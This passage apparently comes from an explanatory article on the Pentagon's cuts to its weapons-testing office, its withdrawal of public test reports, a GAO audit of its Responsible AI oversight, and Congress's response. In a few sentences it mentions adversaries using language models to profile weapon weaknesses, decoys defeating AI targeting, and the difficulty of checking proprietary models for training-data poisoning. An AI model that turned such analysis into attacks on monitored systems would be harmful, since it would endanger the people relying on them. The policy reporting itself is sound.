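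The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years at 237 or more. Some removals were routine, because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged programmes. In other cases the office decided a programme no longer needed its oversight. Even with the shorter list, there are now about 3.8 programmes for each civilian post, up from 2.1.

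New technology may be especially likely to go without the office's oversight. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a faster route for prototypes and urgent purchases, and in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts using it. The office's staff told GAO that the armed services could use this route to avoid operational tests.

GAO acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but concludes that the office can no longer oversee testing as widely or deeply. Staff said the cuts had increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a problem the office missed. This is only mildly reassuring, because the audit ended about a year after the cuts and flaws that only an enemy would trigger might not appear until a war.

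The $300 million in savings is only about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion budget the Pentagon proposed for 2027. The stronger argument for the cuts is that outside reviewers slow programmes down. But Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, complained in an August letter that the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the reorganisation (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

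### Secret test results

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to its public annual reports, which went back 25 years. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Critics quoted in the article see the removal as part of an effort to avoid scrutiny while military spending rises.

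The official's concern is reasonable, because a language model can read 25 years of reports in minutes and list every sensor that had trouble in clutter or jamming. In the example with 50 tricks, a published result that pointed to one of the five that worked would save the enemy most of its search.

Removing the links was a poor remedy, though. Anyone could have copied the reports during the years they were public, and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August for anyone who knew the addresses. POGO has since posted copies. It also argues that the removal appears to break federal laws that require an unclassified annual report and its online publication.

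The office could protect weapons better by dividing its findings between public and classified reports. Congress and the public need to know whether a weapon faced a realistic enemy in its trials and whether it did well enough to be worth buying, but details such as which netting defeats it can go in the classified report. But too much secrecy can hide a flaw from the people who have to fix it, as the German restrictions on mentioning foil did.

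### Oversight of AI

On 14 October 2026, GAO published a separate audit of the Pentagon's AI oversight, focused on "Responsible AI", the department's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. Resistance to enemies is only one part of that programme, but the Responsible AI Division's job includes building trust through testing and monitoring.

The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were still incomplete in April, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other priorities had intervened, including guidance on generative AI, which was arguably more urgent than council meetings. But officials from four parts of the department said they had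 run into problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped solve, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

GAO also asked ten military services and agencies about one AI project each. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the projects included weapons for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage. Nets and decoys would threaten these kinds of system most directly. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four of the ten respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output.

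Ten of 378 projects are too few to represent the whole department, and a project without a "responsible AI" requirement can still be tested thoroughly under another name. The answers about monitoring are harder to excuse, because fast updates depend on someone watching the output.

According to Bot Mutiny, the Air Force also said that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. That makes it harder to check where the training data came from as a guard against poisoning.

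The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing, but officials said the AI office was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was restructuring.

### Congress

Congress has opposed the cuts to the testing office, with limited effect so far. Section 904 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money each year for the office to fulfil its duties. Appropriators also told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026.

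The 2027 act has moved slowly. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but an attempt to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed, as POGO reported in September. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's.

Many legislators also want weapons sooner. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the Pentagon for the "lagging pace" at which it buys innovative technology and for being slow to apply lessons from current wars.

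GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the testing office to oversee middle-tier programmes. That would close the gap its staff are worried about. It could also add about 95 programmes to the current 173, making the list slightly longer than in 2024, when the office had almost three times as many civilian posts.
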